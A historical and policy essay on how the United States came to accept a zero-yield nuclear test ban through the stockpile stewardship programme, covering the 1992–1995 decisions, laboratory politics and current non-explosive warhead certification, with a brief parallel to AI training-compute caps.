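# Stockpile stewardship, American acceptance of a nuclear test ban, and the parallel with AI compute caps

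## What a test ban takes away from a nuclear power

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Nuclear powers had used test explosions since 1945 to develop their weapons and check that they worked. The world total is more than 2,000, according to Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, as reported in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States carried out 1,030 of them, the last on 23 September 1992. In August 1995 President Bill Clinton decided to seek a complete ban, after the directors of the American weapons laboratories assured him that they could maintain the arsenal without tests. They would do so through stockpile stewardship, a programme of inspection, laboratory experiments and computer simulation. The United States was the first country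 to sign the treaty, in September 1996, but the Senate has never consented to ratification.

Whether this substitute for testing made the ban acceptable to the United States depends on what the country had gained from tests and how much of that it still wanted in 1995.

### What the tests were for

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. Conventional explosive sets off the first stage, a fission explosion called the primary, and energy from the primary sets off the second. Many primaries are "boosted", which means a little hydrogen gas inside them undergoes fusion and raises their yield. A primary that yields too little may fail to set off the second stage, so most of the argument about reliability concerns the primary. Its performance margin is the difference between the lowest yield weapons scientists expect from it and the lowest yield that will set off the second stage.

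New designs took up much of the testing. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, a 1997 article from a group that supported the treaty, gives about six test explosions for each new American model and reportedly 22 for each French one. According to the Department of Energy (2015), which owns the American weapons laboratories, the United States deployed over 70 types of nuclear weapon during the Cold War. At six tests each, these would account for a little over 400 tests, well under half of the American total. The rest included trials of ideas that might never enter service, measurements of how materials behave at extreme pressures, and studies of how nuclear explosions affect equipment.

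Designers also used tests to check that warheads were safe in an accident. A warhead should not produce a nuclear explosion if a fire or crash detonates its conventional explosive at a single point. The American rule is that the chance of a nuclear release greater than the energy of two kilograms of high explosive must be less than one in a million (Garwin 1995, *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*). Around 1960, computers could not model such an accident in three dimensions, so designers had to demonstrate safety by experiment.

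For a country that only wants to keep its existing weapons, the most important use of tests is to find and fix faults, but tests did less of this than one might expect. Garwin, a physicist who had worked on thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos in the 1950s, pointed out that no country ever carried out enough tests to measure reliability statistically. Countries instead maintained their weapons by routinely taking them apart, inspecting them and replacing worn parts. A few tests did check whether a weapon would work in conditions its designers had not tried, such as extreme cold or very old boost gas.

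The most careful public review of the faults that did need tests came from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the American government. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) reviewed past problems in the weapon types that the United States planned to keep. They traced these mainly to incomplete or inadequate design work, partly because designers a decade or more earlier knew less and had weaker computers. They judged that the faults had been corrected and that every type had an adequate performance margin. Four of the panel's members had spent long careers in the weapons laboratories. Garwin was also a member, so his paper and the panel's report are not independent evidence.

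Testing also trained people. A designer proposed a device, predicted its yield and found out whether the prediction was right. Drell and colleagues worried that the work had lost some of its "glamor and excitement" and that laboratory managers would have to motivate and reward people who no longer had new weapons to design or test.

Because tests have these different uses, a ban restricts different countries in different ways. According to the Arms Control Association's article, nuclear powers could keep their existing weapons safe and reliable for at least several decades without tests, but could not develop radically new kinds or have much confidence in a new two-stage design. A newcomer could still build a crude fission bomb with reasonable confidence, but would have much less confidence in a boosted weapon and very little in a two-stage one.

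A test ban tends to preserve the position of whoever has already tested most. The American substitute for testing drew on this advantage, since Drell and colleagues proposed to check new computer methods against the large store of data from past tests. Thirty years later, the specialists cited in *Experts* (Losey 2025), a Defense News report, reasoned the same way, agreeing that renewed American testing would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up.

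### The scale of yields

A "test ban" need not mean zero. Before August 1995, Garwin wrote, the nuclear powers seem to have understood the proposed wording as leaving room for small "permitted experiments", with ceilings that ranged from two kilograms of explosive to 100 tons or more. Some people in the American government and Congress wanted several hundred tons. The dispute was about what each level of yield could teach, and the range is enormous: a ten-kiloton explosion is roughly five million times as powerful as one of four pounds. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

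| Nuclear yield | What it can show | Judgement of Drell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None that sustains itself (subcritical experiment) | How weapon materials behave under relevant conditions | Useful; the treaty should allow it |
| Under 4 pounds (hydronuclear test) | At best, that an accidental detonation at one point gives no detectable nuclear yield | No present or anticipated need |
| Up to 100 tons | Parts of the fission process before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
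| About 500 tons | Whether boosting starts | Some value, if the tests never stop |
| 1 kiloton | Upper edge of the "sub-kiloton" tests under debate | Less important than stewardship and wider performance margins |
| Above about 10 kilotons | The primary at full yield and the ignition of the second stage | Possibly necessary after a grave fault, which they did not expect |

Keeping the yield of a hydronuclear test low requires changing the device so much that it no longer behaves like the weapon. Los Alamos carried out 35 of these tests during an earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, and Garwin accepted that they had been useful for developing warheads. But he and the rest of the panel saw no case for using them to detect small changes in an existing warhead.

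The main dispute was over whether to allow tests of up to 500 tons. Supporters had a decent argument. If engineers one day had to remanufacture an ageing primary, a 500-ton test would show whether boosting began properly, and they could extrapolate to the full yield with some confidence. But they would have to test the remanufactured weapon itself, perhaps decades later. A few years of small tests before a ban would improve the theory and the computer codes but provide no direct evidence about a weapon that had not yet been made. Drell and colleagues concluded that a 500-ton allowance would have to be permanent, and that a treaty with such an allowance would limit the size of tests rather than ban them.

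Garwin doubted that the small test would be a reliable check. If the start of boosting is less sensitive to small defects than the full yield is, the test gives no early warning. If it is more sensitive, some good primaries will appear to fail, and the likely response is a redesign that needs full-yield tests. The method works only if both respond similarly to defects, and establishing that would take a proper series of explosions. Other governments would also have had good reason to distrust a "ban" that allowed such tests. A device that weighs a few tens of kilograms and yields a few hundred tons is a serious weapon, and a minority in the United States had urged the development of weapons in that range for about a decade.

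The remaining tests, above about ten kilotons, could show whether a repair to a badly flawed warhead had worked, but no comprehensive ban could allow them. The panel relied instead on the right to withdraw from the treaty.

### What the treaty bans and what it leaves lawful

Negotiators began work on the treaty in Geneva in January 1994. Its central obligation is in Article I, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). Each party agrees not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and not to encourage or take part in them elsewhere. The words "any other" rule out explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. For much of the negotiation, China wanted the treaty to allow these, but it settled for a clause that lets a later conference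 reconsider them.

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration thought a definition unnecessary and probably problematic, as it explained in *Article I*, part of the analysis it sent to the Senate with the treaty. Under the American reading, zero yield, no test may produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Atoms may still split, as they do even in stored plutonium. Garwin noted that three kilograms of one plutonium isotope sitting on a shelf undergo almost a million spontaneous fissions every second.

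Much remains lawful under this reading. The administration's list includes computer modelling, subcritical experiments, research reactors that work in short bursts, and laser fusion, in which lasers heat tiny pellets of fuel inside a vessel. It also includes designing, developing and producing nuclear weapons, as long as nobody explodes one. Preparing for a test is lawful too. Negotiators rejected a proposal to ban preparations because they thought a ban would be unnecessary, hard to define and expensive to verify. The United States also objected because it wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty.

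Under Article IX, the treaty has no end date, but a state may withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must say what the events are, but it does not need anyone's agreement. American documents call this the supreme national interest clause. Drell and colleagues argued that the United States could accept a ban with no end date, and should say openly that it would use the clause if unexpected technical problems required it.

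The treaty is much harder to bring into force than to leave. Article XIV requires ratification by all 44 states named in an annex, so any one of them can keep the treaty from taking effect. Negotiators used data from the International Atomic Energy Agency to choose states that had nuclear weapons or the capacity to make them, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). India, one of the 44, objected to making its consent a condition. By August 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but the treaty was still not in force, according to Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026).

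Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States. Nine were also missing at the end of 2008, according to the foreword to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), because Russia's revocation has offset the one ratification since then. The big powers have not tested since the 1990s under voluntary moratoria, which a government can end without the six months' notice that the treaty would require.

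### Three readings of the claim

The claim that stewardship made the ban acceptable can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Garwin's paper gives a technical reason to doubt that Washington would have refused a test ban without stockpile stewardship. He argued that a country could maintain its weapons by rebuilding them to their original specification with the original materials, either on a schedule or when inspection found a problem. Elaborate simulation might show that a defect was harmless and make a rebuild unnecessary, but he called the choice a matter of "taste, prudence, and resources", and he expected Russia, China and Britain to manage without an American-style programme. Drell and colleagues, by contrast, thought steady support for stewardship was essential for the next few decades, whether or not small tests continued. On their account, small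 tests would not have replaced the programme.

It can also mean that the substitute was sufficient, so that acceptance followed once the laboratories had a good enough replacement for testing. The panel assumed that the United States would keep a credible deterrent, was committed to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and would hold to President George H. W. Bush's 1992 policy of developing no new warhead designs. Without that policy, the country would have wanted new designs from its laboratories, which the panel's favourable verdict did not cover. The substitute therefore only had to replace the part of testing that kept old weapons working, which had never needed many explosions. Washington had already given up the larger part for other reasons. If acceptance includes ratification, the Senate's refusal to ratify the treaty in October 1999, when the programme was well under way, is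 also evidence against sufficiency.

The remaining reading is that stewardship may have been a political concession to win support from the laboratories and from senators who trusted their judgement. The Arms Control Association's article estimated that the programme would cost about $4.5 billion a year over the following five years. It also argued that much of the stewardship share of the National Ignition Facility, a very expensive laser fusion project, had more to do with keeping up expertise, and skills useful if the ban collapsed, than with maintaining the existing warheads. If the political reading is right, Garwin could be correct about the physics and the programme could still have been indispensable, because the president needed the laboratory directors' approval. Supporting this reading would require evidence of what each party asked for and whether it would have opposed the ban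 without it.

The parallel with artificial intelligence draws on all three readings. An AI model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP, and a compute cap would be a legal limit on that number. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, a developer at the cap can build a model that would previously have taken twice the permitted amount. The argument is that the leading states or companies might therefore accept a cap, much as the United States accepted a test ban, because they could still make progress through better algorithms. Supporting this argument would require evidence that better algorithms would deliver enough progress under a cap to satisfy a leader, and that this prospect would change the leader's decision.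 The substitute would also have to do more than in the nuclear case, because stewardship had to preserve existing warheads, while better algorithms would have to keep producing more capable systems.

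## How Washington chose a zero-yield ban, 1992 to 1995

### Congress stops the tests

The United States stopped testing before it had a substitute for tests. The pressure to stop came from Moscow and Congress. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985 and extended the halt through 1986, but the Reagan administration did not follow. Protests in Kazakhstan later forced the main Soviet test site to close. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another year-long halt, which Boris Yeltsin continued. Members of both parties in Congress then introduced a bill to stop American tests for a year, as von Hippel (2019) recounts in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*. Von Hippel, a Princeton professor, had argued against testing and took part in some of the events he describes.

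In October 1992 President Bush reluctantly signed the bill into law as the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, named after its three Senate sponsors. It suspended testing for nine months and required all testing to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then. After the suspension, the laboratories could carry out up to 15 tests before the deadline, including up to three joint tests with Britain, which had no test site of its own. A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that the test was vital to national security.

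Bush asked Congress to reconsider in January 1993, arguing that so few tests would not improve the laboratories' predictions enough to replace testing. Robert Barker, a weapon designer who had served as assistant to the defence secretary for atomic energy, repeated the argument to senators in the hearing printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997). He pointed out that Congress had already asked, in a defence bill for fiscal year 1988, for a programme to reduce dependence on tests. Under that programme, scientists would have checked their new methods against continuing nuclear tests before anyone decided to stop. The 1992 law reversed the order, so the laboratories had to develop their new methods without new tests to check them against.

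Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, acted without waiting for instructions. He wrote to Senator Jon Kyl in 1997 that he had returned from Washington right after the moratorium began and told his staff to shift at once from testing towards a better understanding of the physics. The idea of stewardship therefore began in autumn 1992 as a response to a testing halt that the laboratories had not wanted.

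### The 15 permitted tests

In the spring of 1993 the Department of Energy asked its new secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests: six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. O'Leary was a lawyer and former utility executive with no background in nuclear weapons. She astonished her staff by declining to sign until she had learned more, and she called a meeting with the laboratories and four outsiders.

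A laboratory official who presented the tests later told von Hippel, one of the outsiders, that some would add safety features to Navy warheads, while others would check each weapon type in the stockpile, widen performance margins, fill gaps in basic physics or explore devices that a new nuclear state might build. Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, doubted that these tests met the legal conditions. The only new safety feature proposed was an explosive for submarine missile warheads that is much harder to set off by accident. The Navy had already rejected it because it could make the warheads larger and heavier, which would shorten the missiles' range. The laboratories also did not appear to have a specific concern about any weapon's reliability.

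Sidney Drell, the Stanford physicist who would chair the JASON panel two years later, was another of the outsiders. He argued on political grounds that the administration had to carry out the tests to get the laboratory directors to support ratification of a test ban. Even at this stage, someone close to the decision thought the government would have to give the directors something in return for their support.

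The directors got money instead of tests. Von Hippel, who was in the room, recalls that when O'Leary was clearly unconvinced, Albert Narath, the director of the Sandia laboratory, said the laboratories could see things her way if the government paid them as much for not testing as it had for testing. Von Hippel calls this the origin of the stewardship programme, but he published the story 26 years later and gives only the gist of Narath's words. Hecker's letter shows that the technical idea already existed, so the remark is better evidence about the money than about where the idea came from.

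O'Leary told the National Security Council that neither safety nor reliability required any tests. Von Hippel heard that the secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed her, and that Clinton took her side. In his radio address of 3 July 1993, the president acknowledged that more tests could help the country prepare for a ban and somewhat improve safety and reliability. But he judged that the harm would outweigh these benefits, because American tests would undercut his non-proliferation goals and lead other countries to resume testing. The Department of Energy's *Stockpile stewardship program strategy* records his promise to "explore other means of maintaining our confidence" in the weapons.

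Funding followed within months. Von Hippel joined the White House science office that September and found Robert Bell, of the National Security Council staff, enforcing a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme. Bell's instructions gave the laboratories great freedom over how to spend it. Each of the three laboratory directors listed the investments he considered essential to his laboratory's support of a test ban. The most expensive was Livermore's $3.5 billion laser, the National Ignition Facility. According to the Department of Energy, Congress established stewardship in law through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1994.

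Clinton had also warned in July that if another country broke the moratorium, he would have the Energy Department prepare more tests and would ask Congress to approve them. By September, American satellites had detected preparations at the Chinese test site. China and France both tested in 1995, but the United States did not resume testing.

### Five hundred tons, four pounds or zero

By 1995 officials inside the government were arguing about how large an explosion the treaty should allow. That spring the three laboratory directors went to Omaha, Nebraska, to the headquarters of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American strategic nuclear forces. They met its leaders and those of the Energy Department, the Air Force and the Navy at what participants called the "Confidence Conference". Hecker described the meeting to the historian Richard Rhodes in the National Museum of Nuclear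 Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview* (2001).

The briefing was classified, but Hecker gave Rhodes the outline. The laboratories believed that testing at one kiloton would let them do most of what the existing arsenal needed, because they could extrapolate to full yield from past tests. The benefit shrank at 500 tons and again at 100. At four pounds, Los Alamos still saw value in checking safety, while Livermore thought such experiments mattered less. Hecker estimated that most people at the table favoured a limit of a few hundred tons. They thought it would raise confidence in the existing weapons without allowing new designs, but O'Leary did not accept this.

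Florick (1996) reports in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* that the Defense and State departments wanted to allow small tests, while Energy Department headquarters and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted zero. The Energy Department's laboratories sided with the Pentagon, but headquarters overruled them. Florick, an Air Force officer who had worked on nuclear policy in the Pentagon, thought zero was a mistake.

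| Proposed limit | Who favoured it in 1995 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tons, for about ten years | The Pentagon, to check repairs to defective weapons | Tests would have to continue indefinitely to be useful |
| A few hundred tons | Most participants at Omaha, according to Hecker | Other states would not regard the treaty as a ban |
| 10 tons | Russia, in the Geneva talks | Clinton thought non-nuclear states would refuse to sign |
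| 4 pounds | The United States, in the Geneva talks until August | Other governments saw an American advantage |
| Zero | Energy Department headquarters and the arms control agency | Monitors cannot reliably detect very small tests |

The JASON panel, led by Drell, reported on 3 August. It based its confidence in the existing weapons on more than 1,000 American tests, about 150 of which had involved modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. It found that 500-ton tests would help only if they continued indefinitely, which counted against the Pentagon's ten-year plan. It also suggested that the laboratories could gain confidence more cheaply by widening the margins of existing primaries during maintenance that was due anyway, for example by adjusting the amount of boost gas or refilling it more often.

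The panel warned engineers against trying to improve the weapons, because well-meant changes could make them less reliable. It acknowledged that, over the longer term, remanufactured parts made by different processes might reduce confidence in the weapons. The panel accepted a permanent ban on technical grounds, assuming that no new weapons would be designed. It left the government to weigh any benefit of small tests against their cost and their effect on non-proliferation.

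Some critics thought JASON was too close to the programme. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship* objected to a separate JASON review, for which the Energy Department had asked how stewardship would contribute to science, skills and confidence in the stockpile. The group argued that such narrow questions invited approval. The complaint is weaker against the August 1995 study, because JASON had to judge whether small tests would add much to stewardship, and the laboratories would have preferred a different answer.

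It is harder to tell how much the panel influenced the president. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests*, a Washington Post story printed on the day of the announcement, reports that Clinton decided on the night of Thursday 10 August, after months of bickering and a week after the panel's advice. But Hecker remembered being told by telephone in the first week of August that the decision was zero. The time stamp on the telegram with Clinton's letter to Yeltsin, in the Clinton Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (1995), converts to 11:25 that Thursday night in Washington, so officials had probably drafted the letter before the president formally decided. The panel may well have given scientific backing to a choice that was already close to settled.

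On 11 August Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban and predicted that this would speed up the talks (Clinton, 1995, *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*). In *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1995) complained that Clinton had reversed a policy less than a year old.

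### What the directors told the general

Hecker thought the most important conversation before the announcement was with General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had to advise the president on the ban. In the summer of 1995, Shalikashvili questioned the three laboratory directors at the Pentagon, with two Energy Department officials present.

In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Hecker recalled that Shalikashvili asked whether testing was absolutely necessary to keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not honestly say yes, but that he also could not promise the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests. He believed that if the directors had told Shalikashvili that testing was indispensable, the general would have recommended testing to the president, because he could hardly have overruled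 the people whose confidence was at issue.

The wording of Shalikashvili's question mattered. He asked whether the directors knew they would need tests, so their uncertainty counted in favour of the ban. If he had asked whether they could guarantee the weapons without tests, the same uncertainty would have counted against it. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who wanted testing to continue, made a similar complaint at the 1997 hearing. He told the senators that the government had asked the laboratories how to do their best under a ban. Nobody had asked them how to get the greatest confidence in the weapons, he said, and the answer to that would have been periodic tests of one or two kilotons.

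Hecker was recalling the meeting six years later, and people had accused him of selling out, so he had a reason to present his answer as honest and important. His belief about Shalikashvili is plausible, but it does not settle what Clinton would have done. If von Hippel was correctly informed, Clinton had already overruled a chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two cabinet secretaries about the 15 tests in 1993. A permanent treaty was a harder case because it needed two-thirds of the Senate, and open opposition from the country's top military officer would have made those votes much harder to get.

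Clinton's public account was more confident than Hecker's. In his written statement of 11 August, he said the energy secretary and the directors had "assured" him that "we can meet the challenge of maintaining our nuclear deterrent" without testing (Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*). He added that he could not dismiss the possibility, "however unlikely", that the programme would fall short. On 25 September he said, without that qualification, that the directors' assurances had made his decision possible (Clinton (1995), in *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories*).

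The people who ran the programme later described a weaker assurance than Clinton's. In the record of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Hecker wrote in September 1997 that the laboratories had known they "could not guarantee" the stockpile's safety and reliability indefinitely without testing, but had "reasonable confidence" that stewardship would work, especially with the president's safeguards. Victor Reis, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons programmes, told the senators that the directors had assured the president, through his staff, that stewardship offered "the best chance" of maintaining the stockpile under a ban, given steady funding. Both accounts leave more room for failure than Clinton's wording, although his own caveat about failure narrows the gap.

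Hecker nevertheless had a technical reason to accept the ban. Confidence in the weapons depended on the people who had designed and tested them, and those people were ageing. A test or two a year would not replace them, and he feared it would turn Los Alamos into a repair shop that could fix routine faults but not hard ones. He would have liked both a strong stewardship programme and an occasional test, but if he had to choose, he preferred stewardship. Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, also thought some testing would be useful but believed the programme could work without it.

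### The safeguards and the yearly certificate

Clinton attached six conditions to American participation in the treaty. The State Department published them in the International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*:

1. A stockpile stewardship programme, including a broad range of continuing experiments.
2. Modern nuclear laboratories with research that can attract and keep capable scientists.
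3. The ability to resume testing if the United States ceases to be bound by the treaty.
4. Research to improve the monitoring of other countries' compliance.
5. Intelligence on nuclear arsenals and weapons programmes around the world.
6. Readiness to withdraw under the supreme national interest clause if the government can no longer certify a critical weapon type with high confidence.

Governments often attach safeguards to such treaties. After the 1963 treaty ended American tests in the atmosphere, the United States kept Pacific islands ready in case it resumed them. Hecker credited most of the 1995 safeguards to Shalikashvili and others in the Pentagon. He most valued the promise of strong laboratories and an ambitious stewardship programme.

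The yearly certificate came out of the same Pentagon meeting. Until then, a laboratory director had certified a weapon once, when it entered the stockpile. Hecker worried that a director who lost confidence in a weapon five or ten years later would find it very hard to go to the president, unasked, and say that the country must either retire it or test it. As Hecker understood it, Shalikashvili's solution was to ask the directors every year, so that they would have a regular occasion to report such doubts.

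Each laboratory director writes to the secretaries of energy and defence about the weapons he is responsible for, and Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work. The head of Strategic Command separately sends the defence secretary his own judgement. Reis told the senators that a panel of former weapon designers and military officers first reviewed the arsenal for the commander, weapon by weapon and part by part, without relying on the laboratories. A joint council of the Defense and Energy departments also gives advice. If the two secretaries then tell the president that they can no longer certify a critical weapon type with high confidence, he consults Congress and decides whether to withdraw from the treaty and test.

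Hecker and Tarter had each certified their weapons twice by the autumn of 1997. Hecker told Kyl that his confidence had fallen somewhat since 1992, but manageably. He had encountered several problems that he would once have addressed with a test in the kiloton range, and he was satisfied with the solutions his staff had found by other means.

The last stage is the weak point, because the president promised only to be "prepared" to withdraw, which leaves him free not to. Barker urged the senators to consider whether such a complicated process would ever lead to a test, and Hecker also thought that using the clause would be exceedingly difficult. Tarter recommended keeping two warhead types for each delivery system, so that one could replace the other. Without these backups, he said, the country had to be willing and able to test. The safeguards may have reassured the laboratories and the military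 more by promising money and a hearing than by making a future test likely.

### Did the administration buy the laboratories' support?

Florick raised the charge in 1996, attributing parts of it to an imagined sceptic. The Energy Department and its predecessors had insisted for 50 years that testing was indispensable, then reversed themselves. Stewardship would bring the department about $70 billion over 20 years and a new generation of equipment, which would have been hard to justify without a test ban. He also questioned keeping both laboratories that design warheads. The Galvin Commission, which had reviewed the department's laboratories, had recommended moving Livermore's weapons work elsewhere. Florick suggested that Livermore's survival and the stewardship money might be compensation for military base closures in Northern California.

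The administration announced its decision on the laboratories on 25 September, six weeks after the zero-yield decision. Clinton declared that all three, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, were essential to confidence in the stockpile. According to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995), O'Leary said the Pentagon was not comfortable with a ban unless another laboratory could independently review Los Alamos's work, which Livermore would do. This was a good reason, because without tests a second team of designers is one of the few ways to catch the first team's mistakes. Experts still disagreed about how many laboratories the country needed. A government review cited a University of California panel's advice to keep three for about ten years, but the university managed both Los Alamos and Livermore, so it was hardly a neutral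 adviser.

Much of the evidence supports the charge that there was a bargain. It includes Narath's remark, the $3.6 billion minimum and the directors' lists of essential investments. When the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supported the 1996 budget request before Congress, he cited the tools needed to certify weapons without tests, including the National Ignition Facility. Hecker recalled that Reis used the ban to argue for a larger stewardship budget, and that they spent many days making the case to Congress and the White House budget office. By Hecker's account, the laboratories were in poor shape before August 1995. Budgets had fallen steeply for six years, and some of the best people had left or were preparing to leave, but two years later morale had recovered.

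Still, the government does not seem to have bought a change in the laboratories' technical opinion. Hecker and Tarter both told Kyl in 1997 that their basic view of testing had not changed. Tarter said Livermore's mission had changed instead, from designing new weapons to looking after old ones. The laboratories had wanted the 15 tests, and Los Alamos had wanted the four-pound experiments, but they lost both arguments. Hecker also told the Energy Department not to present him as an advocate of the treaty, because he was not one.

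The money made it easier for the laboratories to accept a ban, but Florick's own figures make it a poor explanation for choosing zero. Seventy billion dollars over 20 years is $3.5 billion a year, close to the minimum that the White House set for the whole weapons programme in 1993, when it still planned to allow small tests. Florick also thought that a treaty allowing small tests, with a tailored stewardship programme, would cost about as much as the administration's plan. The laboratories could therefore have had a similar budget whether or not the treaty allowed tests of up to a few hundred tons.

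### Other reasons for the decision

Clinton explained his choice of zero most fully in his letter to Yeltsin. In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, had agreed to extend it indefinitely and adopted principles that called for a test ban no later than 1996. Clinton told Yeltsin that missing the deadline would create a real risk of undermining the NPT. A treaty that allowed only the established powers to carry out ten-ton experiments would look discriminatory, and non-nuclear states would refuse to sign it. If the treaty allowed everyone to carry them out, countries outside the NPT could use them to improve their own weapons. Some had objected that even the four-pound limit favoured the United States. Clinton disagreed, but he gave up the limit to get a treaty.

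In the letter, Clinton gave the need for agreement in Geneva as the reason for the change of policy. He mentioned stewardship only near the end, among the conditions under which the United States could enter the treaty. He stressed diplomacy because he was writing to persuade Yeltsin, and his statement to Americans on the same day gave much more space to the laboratories. But only the diplomatic argument explains why he moved from four pounds to zero, since the laboratories had not asked for that change.

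The NPT's influence before May is disputed. At the 1997 hearing Senator Carl Levin argued that the indefinite extension would not have been possible without the test ban, while Barker thought it could have happened anyway. Hecker recalled that non-nuclear states had constantly complained to American negotiators about testing, and thought this might have influenced Clinton.

The end of the Cold War had already removed the main reason for testing. Bush had stopped the development of new designs, and the military was asking for none. Tarter told Kyl he did not expect to be able to certify an entirely new warhead without tests. If the military had still wanted such warheads in 1995, stewardship would not have been enough, however large its budget.

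The moratorium had also changed the choice. By August 1995 the laboratories had gone almost three years without a test, and the law would end testing in 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Hecker thought a return to vigorous testing was unrealistic, and he wrote that the prospect of an occasional test was holding the laboratories back from a new approach. The laboratories' practical alternative to zero was a few small explosions a year, which they valued far less than the full-scale tests they had already lost. Without stewardship, Clinton would still have had strong reasons to keep the moratorium, but he would have had more trouble persuading the Pentagon to give up its 500-ton tests. He might also have had to send the Senate a treaty that the Joint Chiefs opposed.

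## How American warheads are certified without explosions

The laboratory directors who went along with the test ban in 1995 also took on the duty of assessing the weapons every year without exploding them. Directors rely on inspections, laboratory experiments and computer calculations, each of which covers part of what a nuclear test used to show. The W76, a warhead on the Navy's submarine missiles, is a useful example. It entered service in 1978, when designers could still test it, and the weapons plants rebuilt it from 2008 to 2018 without a nuclear test. Its yields and margins are secret, but the laboratories have publicly described their methods, which are broadly the same for every warhead.

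### The W76 from inspection to simulation

Each year the Navy sends back a sample of W76s, and workers at the Pantex plant in Texas take them apart to look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. Parts outside the nuclear package, such as the electronics that fire the warhead, are easier to check than the plutonium. Engineers at Sandia can usually test these parts at full scale and in numbers large enough for statistics, according to *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a later JASON review (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005). If an inspection turns up something unexpected, the laboratories investigate whether it could affect the warhead's performance.

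Scientists cannot test a warhead's nuclear parts by detonating them. According to the Department of Energy, its scientists instead divided the operation of a weapon into a sequence of steps, studied each step with models and experiments, and combined the results in large simulation codes.

A warhead's detonation begins when conventional explosives squeeze the pit, the plutonium core of the primary, until it can sustain a chain reaction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. The laboratories therefore need to know how plutonium behaves under sudden pressure and whether this changes as it ages. One tool they use is JASPER, a gas gun in Nevada that fires projectiles at small plutonium samples. It had completed 193 shots by 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) of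 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that has run the weapons programme since 2000.

To study the implosion, engineers at Los Alamos build a full-size mock primary with another heavy metal in place of the plutonium. They detonate the explosives and take X-ray pictures as the metal collapses and begins to flow like a liquid. These hydrodynamic experiments have no nuclear yield, unlike the similarly named hydronuclear tests debated in 1995. Engineers take the pictures at the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility, which has two X-ray beams so that they can see the implosion from two directions.

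Since 1997, the laboratories have also carried out subcritical experiments in tunnels at the Nevada test site, because a substitute metal does not behave exactly like plutonium. These experiments use real plutonium and real explosives, but the designs are scaled down so that no self-sustaining chain reaction can start. NNSA is now building a stronger X-ray machine, Scorpius, to photograph the experiments, along with equipment to measure how close the plutonium comes to a chain reaction. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, puts the cost of the three construction projects at about $3.3 billion and their completion between 2030 and 2033.

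Fusion is the hardest part to study in a laboratory. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal container, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of frozen hydrogen about two millimetres across. For a fraction of a second, the fuel reaches temperatures and pressures like those inside an exploding weapon. Scientists use these shots to check their understanding of boosting and the second stage.

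| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Taking warheads apart | The real weapon, with its real age and flaws | Any explosion |
| X-rays of a mock implosion | A full-size primary as it collapses | Plutonium |
| Subcritical experiment | Real plutonium, squeezed by explosives | Full size, and the chain reaction |
| Fusion shot at NIF | Burning fusion fuel | The fission stage, and the scale of a weapon |
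| Simulation code | The whole sequence, by calculation | Any physics that its authors left out or got wrong |

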